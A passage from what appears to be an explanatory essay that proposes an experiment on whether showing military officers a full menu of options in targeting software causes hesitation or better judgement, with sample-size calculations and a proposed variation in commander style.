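| Full menu that makes officers hesitate | 20% | 20% |
| Full menu that improves their judgement | 30% | 10% |

Both full menus raise waiting from 10% to 20% overall, but only one of them helps.

About 200 officers in each of the three groups, or 600 in total, would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% at the usual 5% significance threshold. The same 600 could provide the data for both columns of the table if each officer judged one scenario of each kind, in random order.

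Detecting a smaller effect would take many more people. On average, a reminder in the shopping experiments multiplied the odds of not buying by 1.48. The same change among officers would raise waiting from 10% to only about 14%, and detecting it would take nearly 1,000 officers per group. An experiment with 200 per group would miss this effect about three times in four, so a null result wouldn't show that the menu was useless. Recruiting that many officers is difficult but possible, since the Israeli study of targeting software had 2,015 participants.

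The researchers could also vary the commander. Half of each group would work for a commander who praises fast decisions, and half for one who asks what other options they considered. If the full menu helped only under the second commander, armies would have to change how they judge their officers as well as which options the software shows.
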